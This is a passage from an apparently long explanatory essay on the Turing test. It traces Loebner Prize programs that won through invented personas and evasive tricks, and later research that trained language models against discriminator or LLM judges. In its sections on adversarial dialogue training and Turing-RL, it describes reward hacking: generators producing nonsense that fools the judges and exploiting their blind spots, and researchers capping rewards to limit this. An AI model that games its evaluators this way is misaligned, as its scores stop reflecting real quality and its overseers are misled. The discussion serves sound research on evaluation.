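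There is weak evidence that the extra time helped the judges. In the five-minute games with Prolific participants, LLaMA had won 65 per cent and ELIZA 27 per cent, and each won roughly ten points less in the longer games. Either drop could be due to chance, and within the longer experiment the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. The fall from GPT-4.5's 76 per cent to GPT-5's 59 per cent doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the model changed along with the time limit. It is fairly clear that fifteen minutes were not enough for ordinary judges to expose these models, but two time limits are too few to extrapolate to two hours.

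The evidence on expertise is mixed. In all three experiments, people who said they knew more about language models, or who used chatbots more often, were not reliably better judges. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts for their language and vision tasks. In the language tasks, the experts were better than other judges at recognising machine answers, but not human ones. Other judges improved after training with feedback, but not by a statistically significant amount. Neither study recruited people who had practised detecting language models in conversation, which is a different skill from knowing how the models work. Jones and Bergen list expert judges, practice with feedback, rewards for correct verdicts and tests lasting an hour or more as future work.

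### A bet with stricter rules

One longer test has had written rules since 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, which goes to a charity the winner chooses.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure. Three judges each question one computer and three people by text message, for two hours apiece, which comes to 24 hours of interviews. The people must be strangers to the judges, and everyone may invent a life story. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

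- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

This test allows longer questioning than Jones and Bergen's but produces fewer verdicts. GPT-4.5's 254 games with the persona prompt add up to roughly 18 hours, but no judge had more than five minutes to follow up a suspicious reply. Under the rules of the bet, a judge can return to a subject an hour later and check whether the story has changed. But a round of interviews produces only three verdicts on the computer, so luck matters a great deal. Even a perfect copy of a person could fail the second condition, because chance would often place two of the three people above it. The rules require at least three such rounds in a session and leave the details to a committee, which also picks the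 judges "using its best judgment". The rules don't require the judges to be experts.

Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the prediction site Metaculus whether a computer would pass in time for Kurzweil to win his bet, and they put the chance at 85 per cent. Their median date for a pass in a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was May 2029.

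### Has the test been passed?

Jones and Bergen say that language models have passed the Turing test, provided that "the test" means what they call the standard version, with three parties, five minutes and non-expert judges. Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) goes further. It carries an essay arguing that the answer to Turing's question about flexible, general competence now looks like yes, and cites a result from March 2025. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) allows that language models have "by many measures" passed, but treats whether ChatGPT is intelligent as a separate question.

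Even Kurzweil, who has good reason to welcome an early pass, considers short chats too weak a test. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that he did not think fifteen minutes would be sufficient. He had earlier predicted a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed. Kapor, in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), required a computer to communicate by text "at least as competently as a person", a much higher standard than going undetected in small talk.

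Turing does not choose between them in his paper. Jones and Bergen write that he suggested a length of five minutes, but that figure comes from his prediction. Language models have fulfilled the prediction, since both GPT-4.5 and LLaMA won more than 30 per cent of their games even without the persona prompt. But ELIZA reached 27 per cent with the Prolific judges, so 30 per cent would be a poor pass mark. Copeland's standard compares the machine with a man pretending to be a woman, and Jones and Bergen did not run the games needed to apply it.

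It seems reasonable to accept the claim about the standard version. The experiments had a sensible design, a weak machine as a check, and a replication with more time, and the models still passed. Critics who want a harder version can make a testable prediction, for example that trained judges with an hour and a reward for accuracy will identify the model 80 per cent of the time.

A failure there would show that the models still differ from people in some way that a good judge can detect. It would not show that they lack intelligence because, as French argued, a good enough judge can detect differences that have nothing to do with intelligence. The judges who relied on jailbreaks were looking for such a difference. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test is best understood as measuring humanlikeness, and that in 1950 lack of intelligence looked like the main thing that would give a machine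 away. Machines can now do sums and play chess better than people, so judges look for something else. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a Cambridge research centre about a new article in *Science*, describes the Turing test as largely abandoned as a formal benchmark years ago. The article argues that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still influences how people talk about AI, and that evaluators should stop asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human.

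## What did contest designers learn when passing became the goal?

ELIZA, the old chatbot in Jones and Bergen's experiments, was one of the first programs to show how little a machine needs to seem to understand people. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote it between 1964 and 1966. Later programmers used its methods to win contests modelled on the Turing test, and some explained how they did it.

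### ELIZA and PARRY

In 1962 Weizenbaum published an article, "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", with the emphasis on "appear". Gonçalves contrasts this with Turing's question of whether a machine could learn enough to imitate intelligence. According to Gonçalves, Weizenbaum left learning out and built the simplest program he could, to see whether people would still attribute intelligence to it. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper on ELIZA explained how the program worked so that readers would stop being impressed by it.

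ELIZA looks for certain words in what the user types and fills in a prepared reply. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist who encourages patients by reflecting their statements back to them. If a user types that her boyfriend made her come here, ELIZA swaps the pronouns and replies, "Your boyfriend made you come here". Wallace points out in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E* that users who type "I need some help", "I need some money" or "I need some love" all get the same question about what it would mean to have it. These replies seemed plausible largely because ELIZA played a therapist, who can answer a question with another question without knowing anything about the subject.

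Hutchens (1997) recounts in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* that people's reactions to ELIZA disturbed Weizenbaum. Some psychiatrists thought the program could grow into an almost automatic form of therapy, and Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to be left alone with it. Other people believed it had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language. They were wrong, because ELIZA's method keeps a user talking but doesn't help with tasks that require correct replies. However, nobody had asked these users to judge whether they were talking to a program or a person.

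In 1972, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby ran an imitation test with PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient. PARRY was more elaborate than ELIZA. It kept track of the conversation and of a simulated state of mind, and it gave angry replies when provoked. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994), the usual explanation is that paranoid patients often give unresponsive or irrelevant answers, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum replied with a parody, a model of an autistic patient that never answers and so needs only a typewriter, with no computer attached.

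Shieber named this trick "PARRY's finesse". The designer picks a character who would be expected to make the mistakes that the program makes anyway.

### The first Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, who manufactured theatre equipment in New York, offered $100,000 for the first program to pass the Turing test and a smaller annual prize for the best entry. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Dennett chaired the prize committee, Weizenbaum was a member, and Shieber and Block were among the referees.

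The committee knew that no program of the time could pass as human in an open conversation, so it made the test easier. The judges had to keep to a single topic for each player, human or machine, and talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". Dennett himself had warned in 1985 that restricting the judges' questions leads people to overrate programs.

Ten judges with no special knowledge of computers questioned six programs and two people. Faulty equipment had reduced the number of people from four to two, and press deadlines cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. The judges ranked all eight from least to most human, then drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people. On average, they ranked the two people as the most human, but five of the ten judges took the winning program for a person. Across all six programs,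 judges made this mistake in 8 of 60 verdicts.

The scoring may have caused one or two of these errors. The organisers had told the judges that at least two players were human, and there were now exactly two, so a judge who mistook a person for a machine also had to mistake a machine for a person. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases.

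The winner was Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, and its topic was "whimsical conversation". Like ELIZA, it matched keywords and repeated the judges' remarks with the pronouns swapped, often badly. When one judge ended a sentence with "aren't you?", its garbled reply ended with "aren't i?" Whimsy is a style, not a topic, and almost any reply can pass as whimsical, so judges could excuse the nonsense and still give the program credit whenever a reply happened to fit.

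After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times. Both methods broke the rule against trickery, so the committee had in effect banned the questions most likely to reveal the machine. Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding a loophole, but producing nonsense that judges would excuse was no use for any other task.

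### Springs and wings

Shieber concluded that the prize should not exist in that form. He argued that a prize helps a technology when it has a clear purpose and sets a task just beyond what people can already do. In 1959, for example, the engineer Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a half-mile figure of eight. Engineers already understood the science, and a team won his prize in 1977.

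For comparison, Shieber imagined an annual prize, founded in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner has springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing in a year, so the sensible strategy is to build bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, everyone is still building springs, and the head of the committee announces that human flight has made little progress.

Epstein had said much the same after the 1991 contest, telling an audience that the field had made little progress since ELIZA. Shieber thought this was quite wrong, because researchers had made many small advances in the science of language. None of these advances would help in a seven-minute chat, which is why few researchers entered. In 1992 the number of programs fell from six to three, and Weintraub won again with the same strategy, this time on the topic "men vs. women".

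Shieber doubted that better rules would solve the problem. At the Message Understanding Conferences, where the American government sponsored tests of language software, he had seen entrants similarly moving towards keyword-spotting and other shortcuts suited to the exact task. He thought any test of behaviour that the programs of the day could manage would reward such shortcuts. He proposed instead an occasional award, like a Nobel prize, for discoveries that experts judged important. This would have avoided rewarding tricks, but it would not have measured how well a machine performs.

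In his reply, *why a loebner prize*, Loebner wrote that his main purpose was to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades but never run. He also believed that the contest would advance artificial intelligence and measure its progress. He expected a guaranteed prize to attract entrants, and the weakness of the early winners to encourage others to beat them. He argued that holding the contest every year gave designers time to pursue long-term goals. In response to the comparison with springs, he argued that a serious effort to fly with them might at least have improved springs, which would have made coach travel more comfortable.

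The argument about time is weak. A designer who needs ten years to invent the wing will lose to designers who use springs for the first nine, and a prize of a couple of thousand dollars will not pay for the work. Loebner's point about springs is better, because research does produce useful things that nobody planned. One can check whether the contest produced any by looking at what later entrants built.

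### Winning an open conversation

In 1995 the organisers removed the limit on topics and allowed trick questions. The judges were now mostly computer journalists, and the programs did considerably worse than before. Even so, PC Therapist won the prize for the fourth time.

It beat a program by Thomas Whalen, who had won in 1994. Whalen's software answered questions in ordinary English about a particular subject, a useful ability that suited a contest with fixed topics. For the open contest, he invented a character whose ignorance would limit the conversation, a barely literate night cleaner who read no newspapers, missed the evening's television and was in trouble over a stolen radio. The program did well when judges asked about the radio but badly on most other topics.

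Whalen noticed afterwards that judges preferred their own topics to the program's. They were also less tolerant of "I don't know" than of an irrelevant remark. An information service should admit when it has no answer, so the contest discouraged behaviour that would have made the program useful.

Jason Hutchens, an engineer at the University of Western Australia, entered the 1996 contest to show that something was wrong with it. He gave himself one month to beat people who had worked on their programs for years. He read the transcripts of earlier contests and found that the surest sign of a machine was word-for-word repetition. He also thought long replies seemed more human than short ones.

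His program, HeX, worked through a list of methods until one of them produced a reply:

- It looked for a prepared answer that it had not already used.
- If there was none, it checked for common tricks, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered them with a joke.
- It then tried a generator that strung words together according to how often they followed one another in other texts.
- If the result was not good enough, it turned the judge's own sentence into a reply, using one of hundreds of templates.

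The judges could watch each message appear as it was typed, so Hutchens made his program, HeX, simulate typing speed, pauses and spelling mistakes. HeX won, according to the University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize*. When asked to do sums, it made jokes. Hutchens could easily have programmed it to do arithmetic, but he had no reason to because a joke was enough.

*Human-Computer Conversation* reports that the organisers later controlled typing speed, which closed one loophole. They could not easily ban invented personas. In 1997 the winning program narrowly beat one that claimed to be a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island.

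Richard Wallace, whose program A.L.I.C.E. won in 2000 and 2001, got further by expanding ELIZA's method. ELIZA had about 200 rules for matching remarks to replies, and A.L.I.C.E. had about 41,000. The program talked to the public on the web and recorded remarks it had no specific reply to. Wallace and his volunteers then wrote the missing replies, starting with the most common remarks. The program gave noncommittal answers to everything else. Wallace did much the same at parties when someone asked whether he had seen last night's game. He had no interest in sport, so he would say no and ask who won.

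Collecting common questions and writing an answer to each is probably the contest technique most likely to be useful elsewhere. It should work wherever many people ask the same things. But somebody has to write every answer, and good replies to common remarks are little evidence of how the program would handle an unusual one. In *Introducing MegaHAL* (1998), Hutchens and Alder accepted that the contest stimulated interest and might lead to techniques with other uses, but they did not think it was advancing artificial intelligence, because the prize was too small to attract serious research groups.

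Loebner and AI researchers were often on poor terms. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, offered $100 to anyone who could stop the contest. Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor, because the contest would end when someone won the grand prize. The whole prize committee had resigned by the time Loebner wrote *Re: Turing Test question* (2001), in which he recalls adding a requirement that the winning program also handle sound and images. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that he was disappointed with the programs after that year's contest. According to *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016), nobody had yet won the main prize.

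Loebner (2003), in *Letters*, called the test "one measure of intelligence" and thought a program that passed would likely do well on other measures too. The contests could not settle this because no program passed. But for at least a decade, designers could win without giving their programs other abilities, which is evidence against the weaker hope that getting closer to passing would require those abilities.

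### A boy from Odessa

The University of Reading held its own contest at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. Thirty judges held five-minute conversations, and ten of them took the program Eugene Goostman for a person. Its character was a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, who spoke English as a second language. Vladimir Veselov, one of its programmers, explained that the boy could claim to know anything, but that gaps in his knowledge would seem reasonable at his age. His background also excused clumsy English and misunderstood questions.

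PARRY had relied on the same trick, using a patient instead of a child. The rules rewarded designers for lowering the judges' expectations, which does not help in any task where the answer matters. If the designers had given the same program the biography of an adult from London, it would have made the same errors, but the judges would have had no reason to excuse them. The persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's experiments also made GPT-4.5 more convincing by giving it a character, although the model had far fewer weaknesses for the persona to mask.

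With only 30 verdicts, a result of 33 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 19 to 51 per cent. Earlier programs had scored higher, also in small trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the result with PC Therapist's 50 per cent in 1991 and an even higher figure for Cleverbot in 2011. Hernández-Orallo judged the 33 per cent result no better than earlier ones in the Loebner Prize and called the publicity "preposterous".

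### Playing like a person

BotPrize, which Hernández-Orallo also lists among the imitation tests, involved no conversation. Philip Hingston, a computer scientist at Edith Cowan University in Australia, started it in 2008 to find out whether a computer could pass for a human player in the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. In the 2012 contest, people and programs played together and could use a special gun to mark an opponent as human or machine. A player's "humanness" score was the share of the marks it received that were "human."

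Two programs shared the prize. The University of Texas at Austin, whose researchers built one of them, reported that judges marked both programs as human about 52 per cent of the time, while the human players averaged about 40 per cent. If judges had assessed people and programs equally often, they would have been right 44 per cent of the time. As in the five-minute tests with GPT-4.5, they noticed a difference between people and programs but mistook which was which.

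The Texas team had to stop its program from playing too well. A program that learns only to defeat its enemies develops perfect aim, which reveals that it isn't human. The researchers made the program's aim worse at long distances and during rapid movement, and let the program improve within those limits. The other winner, MirrorBot, imitated the movements of players it met.

These methods are useful in games because many people prefer an opponent that behaves like a person, though the methods do little to improve a program's play. In this setting, a high score on an imitation test measures something close to what the designer wants. Weintraub and Hutchens had no such product in mind, since nobody needs a program that dodges questions as a person might.

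### Tests without an impostor

Some researchers turned to tests that didn't require deception. In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge. He objected that the Turing test forces a machine to pretend to be someone, and that free conversation lets it avoid hard questions by joking or changing the subject. His test therefore consists of questions with fixed answers, which can be scored without a judge.

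In one of Levesque's questions, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the program must say what is too big. A person knows that it is the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", the answer becomes the suitcase, though the sentence is nearly the same. Levesque wanted questions that a program could not answer by counting which words tend to appear together. The program would have to know something about trophies and suitcases, and jokes like HeX's would score no points.

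Programs did poorly on the test at first, and the best one in a 2016 contest answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly. But by 2019 researchers had passed 90 per cent on the standard set of 273 questions. They took a language model already trained on a huge amount of text and trained it further on tens of thousands of similar questions collected for the purpose. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023), two of whom had helped Levesque develop the test, accepted that programs had beaten it but not that machines had therefore acquired common sense.

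Fixed answers had removed the judge and the incentive to deceive, but Goodhart's law still applied to the test. Levesque had expected that a program would need common sense to do well. But a program could also do well by training on similar questions, and nobody could tell from the score how much common sense and training had each contributed.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made a broader criticism in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected that imitation tests leave the definition of intelligence to human judges, who have no clear definition either. He also argued that a high score on any fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can achieve one by building in knowledge or adding training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, and published a set of visual puzzles to test this. That measure would count against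 a system like the 2019 language model, which needed tens of thousands of practice questions.

In December 2024, Chollet wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines. This somewhat resembles Turing's test, since people look for a difference and the machine succeeds if they cannot find one. However, only differences in the person's favour count, so a machine would gain no advantage by slowing down its arithmetic or inventing a childhood. The testers can also keep devising new tasks after the machine's designers have finished their work.

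### Were the contests a misuse of Turing's test?

Gonçalves blames the contests, not the test. He points out that Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, never planned to run practical Turing tests, and used Turing's proposal to define the problem they were working on. Gonçalves argues that Weizenbaum changed the proposal's meaning in 1966 by describing the ELIZA experiment as a "striking form of Turing's test", and that the Loebner Prize followed his example. If Turing's test excludes machines engineered to pass it, then PC Therapist and HeX were never eligible, and their success doesn't count against Turing.

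The 1950 paper gives a further reason to doubt that Turing had a rule against machines built for the game. When he sets out which machines may take part, he permits "every kind of engineering technique", including methods whose results the engineers cannot explain. He excludes "men born in the usual manner" but doesn't mention machines built for the game, though this would have been the natural place to rule them out.

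Gonçalves relies on a passage about human fallibility, but even that passage begins by describing how to prepare a machine "for its part in the imitation game" by teaching it. A designer who aims to pass may therefore still qualify if the machine learns its behaviour.

Turing's 1951 remark about cheating is better evidence for Gonçalves's view, but it concerns only machines whose teachers decided in detail how they would turn out. It applies to HeX, since Hutchens wrote most of its replies himself, but not to a machine that learns to win by trial and error, because its teachers chose only the goal of winning. A rule based on the remark would exclude the Loebner winners but admit a model trained on judges' verdicts.

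A simpler reason to call the 1991 contest a misuse is that it restricted the topics, whereas Turing let the interrogator ask about anything. The contest lifted that restriction in 1995. In 2003 Loebner asked how his contest then differed from the exercise Turing had described. The main difference was that it gave a prize every year to a program that had failed the test.

Gonçalves's rule would also be hard to enforce. An inspector could recognise a program made of prepared replies, and might find suspicious training data, such as the transcripts of earlier Loebner contests that Hutchens used to train MegaHAL in part. But a designer's purpose is harder to establish. Volunteers improved A.L.I.C.E. by studying what the public said to it, which would have made it a better chatbot even without a contest. Similarly, a company that wants its language model to be pleasant to talk to may raise the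 model's win rate without having a test in mind.

Organisers could get some of the benefit without investigating anyone's motives. They could choose the systems themselves, use versions released before they announced the test, and publish any instructions they gave the systems. A contest cannot easily work this way because its organisers have to tell designers in advance what will win the prize.

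## What happens when a model is trained to be taken for a person?

Designers of contest programs improved them by hand, reading old transcripts to find what had given a program away and fixing it before the next contest. Reinforcement learning can automate this if a trained model replaces the human judges and its verdict on each reply becomes the reward. Researchers tried this on chatbots in 2017, and some now use it to make language models imitate particular people.

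### A judge in the training loop

The chatbots of 2017 learned to predict the next line of a conversation from large collections of dialogue. They often gave dull, repetitive answers like "I don't know", which suit almost any remark. One remedy was to reward specific qualities, such as informativeness. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017), several of whose authors had tried this, points out that no hand-written list covers everything that makes a conversation good. Its method instead borrowed the idea of the Turing test and rewarded replies that a discriminator classified as human.

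Their system has two networks. The generator writes a reply to the preceding lines of dialogue, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a person wrote it. After training each network separately, the researchers trained them together in a repeating cycle:

1. The discriminator trains on real replies from film subtitles, labelled as human, and on the generator's replies to the same lines, labelled as machine. It does this five times for each update of the generator.
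2. The generator writes a new reply, and the discriminator's estimate that it is human becomes the reward.
3. The algorithm makes replies that scored better than expected more probable, and the others less probable.
4. The generator also trains directly on the real reply.

Without the last step, training broke down within a few hours. If the generator got slightly worse, the discriminator identified nearly all its replies as machine-generated, and the rewards were uniformly low. These rewards showed that the replies were bad but gave no information about what a good reply would look like. Turing had foreseen this difficulty, noting that rewards and punishments alone give a pupil little information.

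Giving a whole reply a single reward can also penalize good words along with bad ones. If someone asks the generator its name and it answers "I don't know" where a person would have answered "I am John", the word "I" receives the same penalty as the rest, even though it was a good start. In a second version of the method, the researchers also scored unfinished replies, by completing each one five times at random and averaging the discriminator's estimates. This gave slightly better results but took far more computing, since a 20-word reply needs 100 completions.

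Li and colleagues then asked people to compare the new system's replies with an earlier chatbot's. Three judges assessed each of 200 examples. They preferred the new system in 62 per cent of cases and the old one in 18 per cent, with the rest tied. In simulated three-turn conversations, the figures were 72 and 10 per cent. The judges were choosing the better reply rather than the more human one, so the results are good evidence that training for human likeness also improved quality.

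The method may have worked so well because the old replies were so poor. A chatbot that keeps saying "I don't know" can improve a lot by sounding more like a person. When the researchers tried it on machine translation, they saw no clear improvement. They suspected that the method helps most when a model's output is very different from human writing and many outputs would be acceptable.

### Judges that reward nonsense

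Li and colleagues also trained a separate judge to measure how human the replies were. Their best system fooled it about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a standard chatbot. A perfect imitation would fool the judge half the time, but so would a terrible one if the judge were only guessing. They therefore checked the judge with four tests whose correct results were known. In one, both sets of dialogues came from people, so the judge should have been right only half the time. In another, it had to tell real dialogues from random lines, and a perfect judge would always be right. On average, the judge's error rate was 19 percentage points away from the correct value.

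The judge also had a weakness with chatbots that choose words at random. Instead of picking the most probable word at each step, such a chatbot draws words in proportion to their probability. Random drawing fooled the judge 37 per cent of the time, almost four times as often as the system trained to fool a discriminator, yet some of its replies were gibberish, such as "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects". Anyone comparing the two systems only by how often they fooled the judge would have chosen random drawing. To expose this problem, the researchers measured how well a judge could tell each system's replies from randomly chosen human lines. It was right 95 per cent of the time for the trained system but only 68 per cent for random drawing.

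Training against a weak judge can have the same result. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018) warn in *Dialogue Generation* that a poor discriminator gives an unstable reward and may lead the generator to produce nonsense.

In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced such nonsense to build a better judge. They trained a generator against a discriminator until the generator fooled it often enough, then trained the discriminator on the generator's replies, and repeated the cycle. After five rounds, the generator answered "Why does anything exist?" with a sentence that began "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother". The discriminator classified this as human, probably because its training data had contained nothing similar.

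When the discriminator was trained only against the latest generator, it stopped detecting the tricks that earlier generators had used. Gao and colleagues therefore kept the replies from every round and trained the discriminator on all of them. They also reset the generator before each attack, because a generator that had learned to write ungrammatical nonsense was hard to train back to normal English. The table shows how often three judges could tell a human reply from a machine's.

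| Source of the machine replies | Judge trained once | Judge trained against the latest generator | Gao and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, most probable words | 81% | 54% | 88% |
| DialoGPT, words drawn at random | 46% | 48% | 70% |
| The hardest generator in the game | 52% | 41% | 85% |
| GPT-3, most probable words | 70% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-3, words drawn at random | 46% | 59% | 63% |

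The new judge was clearly better, including on GPT-3, which it had never trained against. But when GPT-3 sampled its words at random, the judge was right only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It still fell far short of a verifier, because resisting the attacks it had trained on did not guarantee that it would resist new ones. The generator's attacks did become more fluent. By round 40, its answer to the same question began "Man, as an Buddhist", which sounds like something a person might post online.

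A judge can also be accurate and still make a poor reward. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) trained six automatic judges to assess how players moved through a three-dimensional environment, and compared them with human judges. The best were highly accurate at telling people from programs, but could not reliably predict people's finer judgments about how humanlike a program's movement was. Training depends on those finer judgments. If a program that keeps walking into walls and one that moves almost naturally both score close to zero, the algorithm has no basis for favoring the second. Rewarding skill at the task can't replace such a judge either, because a program can navigate proficiently without moving like a human, as *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022) notes.

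### Imitating one particular user

Companies that build AI assistants want to test them with realistic users, but recruiting thousands of people for every test is slow. A language model could play the user instead, but most models are trained to be helpful assistants and are bad at this role. When asked to write a user's next message, GPT-5 tends to write a long, polished and hedged one, while real users often write things like "is it safe to drink the rain".

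Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a small model to imitate a particular person, using a method they call Turing-RL. The model receives several of that person's past conversations, a short description of their habits written by another model, and the conversation so far, then writes the person's next message. The researchers used conversations between people and chatbots, and discussions on Reddit.

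They started with Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, and first trained it to copy real messages. They then used a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, as the judge. It receives the person's history and the current conversation, followed by the real and generated messages in random order. It then gives a rating from 1 to 7, where 1 means the real message is certainly the human one, 7 means the generated message certainly is, and 4 means either is equally likely.

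Turing let the interrogator decide what counts as human, but this judge has detailed instructions. It gives a message up to one point each for responding to the right part of the conversation, having a plausible aim, and matching the person's style and length. It then determines the rating by subtracting penalties for faults such as copying earlier text or sounding like a chatbot. Signs of a chatbot include phrases like "You're absolutely right" and too many dashes.

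In one training example, a chatbot had explained where rain comes from and offered to say more about the water cycle. The real user replied with a question about drinking rain, while the model generated "What is the water cycle?" The judge gave the model's question full marks for responding to the conversation but only 0.3 for style, because this user usually typed in lower case and left out question marks. The real message scored 2.8 and the generated one 2.0, so the rating was 3. If the same question in lower case had scored 0.9 for style, the rating would have risen to 4. Copying a person's punctuation is a legitimate part of imitating them, but it can earn as much reward as choosing a more plausible question.

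### From ratings to training

The researchers convert the rating *s* into a reward with this formula:

Reward = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6

A rating of 1 gives a reward of zero, a 4 gives one half, and anything from 5 to 7 gives two thirds. Wang and colleagues capped the reward because a message that seems much more human than the real one is probably exploiting the judge. They had seen such reward hacking in preliminary experiments but don't describe the messages.

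The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares their rewards. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm then makes the words in answers with positive advantages more probable and those in answers with negative advantages less probable. GRPO uses the group's average as the expected reward, which Li and colleagues had needed an additional network to estimate.

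Turing-RL uses groups of four. The table gives the calculation for a hypothetical group with ratings of 3, 4, 5 and 7.

| Rating | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | −1.51 | −1.18 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.51 |
| 5 | 0.67 | +0.90 | +0.17 |
| 7 | 0.67 | +0.90 | +1.52 |

With the cap, the algorithm reinforces the messages rated 5 and 7 equally. It would otherwise have reinforced the message rated 7 nine times as strongly as the one rated 5. If all four messages score 5 or higher, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the judge on that example.

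GRPO has two other safeguards against sudden changes. It limits how much each update can gain from changing a word's probability, in this case to the gain from a change of about 20 per cent. It also slightly penalises the model for moving away from its starting version, which had learned from real messages. These safeguards slow reward hacking but don't prevent it, because many small updates can add up to a large change.

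The cap is a sensible precaution, but it has limits. A rating of 5 still earns more than a 4, so the model gains by seeming slightly more human than the actual person. A cap of 4 would better match the goal of being indistinguishable from the person. A message that earns a 5 through a trick also gets the same reward as one that earns it honestly, so the cap only removes the incentive to take the trick further.

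Wang and colleagues also penalise messages that are much shorter or longer than the real one. On Reddit, a message can be between 80 and 110 per cent of the real length without penalty. One that is half the real length loses about 0.17, equivalent to a full point on the judge's scale, and one that is twice as long loses about 0.12. The range is wider in chat, at 60 to 140 per cent. This penalty conflicts slightly with their argument that a simulator shouldn't have to match one particular message, since a person could have given a longer or shorter reply, but it stops the model from exploiting any preference the judge has for very short answers.

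### What human judges thought

The researchers recruited 360 people through Prolific to read a user's history and choose which of two messages the user had written. They tested Turing-RL against two baselines. One was the starting version, which had only learned to copy real messages. The other, Sim-RL, was trained with the same algorithm but rewarded for how closely its message matched the real one in content. Each win rate comes from 600 judgments.

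| Model | Win rate, chat | Win rate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 49% | 41% |
| Sim-RL | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, Turing-RL was clearly better than the starting version, but no better than Sim-RL. On chat, it had the highest win rate, and both differences were statistically significant by the usual standard, though neither would be after a strict correction for four comparisons.

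The chat result shows that the model had become more convincing to these judges, but it may not have become more like the users. An indistinguishable imitation would win half the time, and both baselines had already reached that level. Judges picked Turing-RL's messages over the real ones 57 per cent of the time. By the researchers' reasoning about the cap, a rate above half, which GPT-4.5 also reached, can be a warning sign. However, 57 per cent is not extreme, and the human judges had not seen the training judge's instructions.

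The human judges may not have been very good. Half of them spent less than about 34 seconds on each Turing-RL chat example, including a comprehension question. Wang and colleagues compared them with another AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the majority verdict on 50 users from each source. Sonnet was usually at least as accurate as the people, and both found Turing-RL the hardest model to detect. The comparison slightly favours Sonnet because it excludes the cases that Sonnet rated 4, whereas the people always had to choose. Sonnet also worked from the same kind of instructions as the training judge, so it might share some of that judge's blind spots. The researchers warn that a simulator may learn to exploit such blind spots, and they regard their human evaluation as only a partial answer to this problem.

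In Sonnet's other scores, GPT-5 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model were not much better at passing for the user than the small model was before training, though both are far more capable. After training with Turing-RL, the small model beat both. A model can therefore get better at passing for a person without approaching the abilities of models that pass less often.

Seeming like the user was also very different from predicting what the user would say. The researchers measured how much of the real message's content appeared in the generated one. Turing-RL did about as well as Sim-RL, which had been trained for that, but it scored only about 5 out of 100 on chat and 3 on Reddit. Exact prediction is an unreasonable standard, because the same person might say many things. But a developer who wants to know which questions users will ask can't assume that a convincing simulator will generate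 them.

### Turning likeness into a score

A judge's overall verdict doesn't reveal what the model is learning to imitate. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) broke human-likeness down into explicit traits. They asked GPT-5 to pick the human in each of 557 games from Jones and Bergen's Turing tests and give its reasons. GPT-5 was right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the original judges. Hasan and colleagues then condensed GPT-5's 2,735 reasons into 32 traits, such as "Uses lowercase texting style".

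GPT-5 then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait. The researchers fitted a statistical model that gave each trait a weight according to how well it helped separate people from machines. This identified the human or machine correctly about 77 per cent of the time, even with only the 16 most important traits. Adding up the 16 ratings, each multiplied by its weight, gives a score for any conversation. These are some of the weights:

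| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
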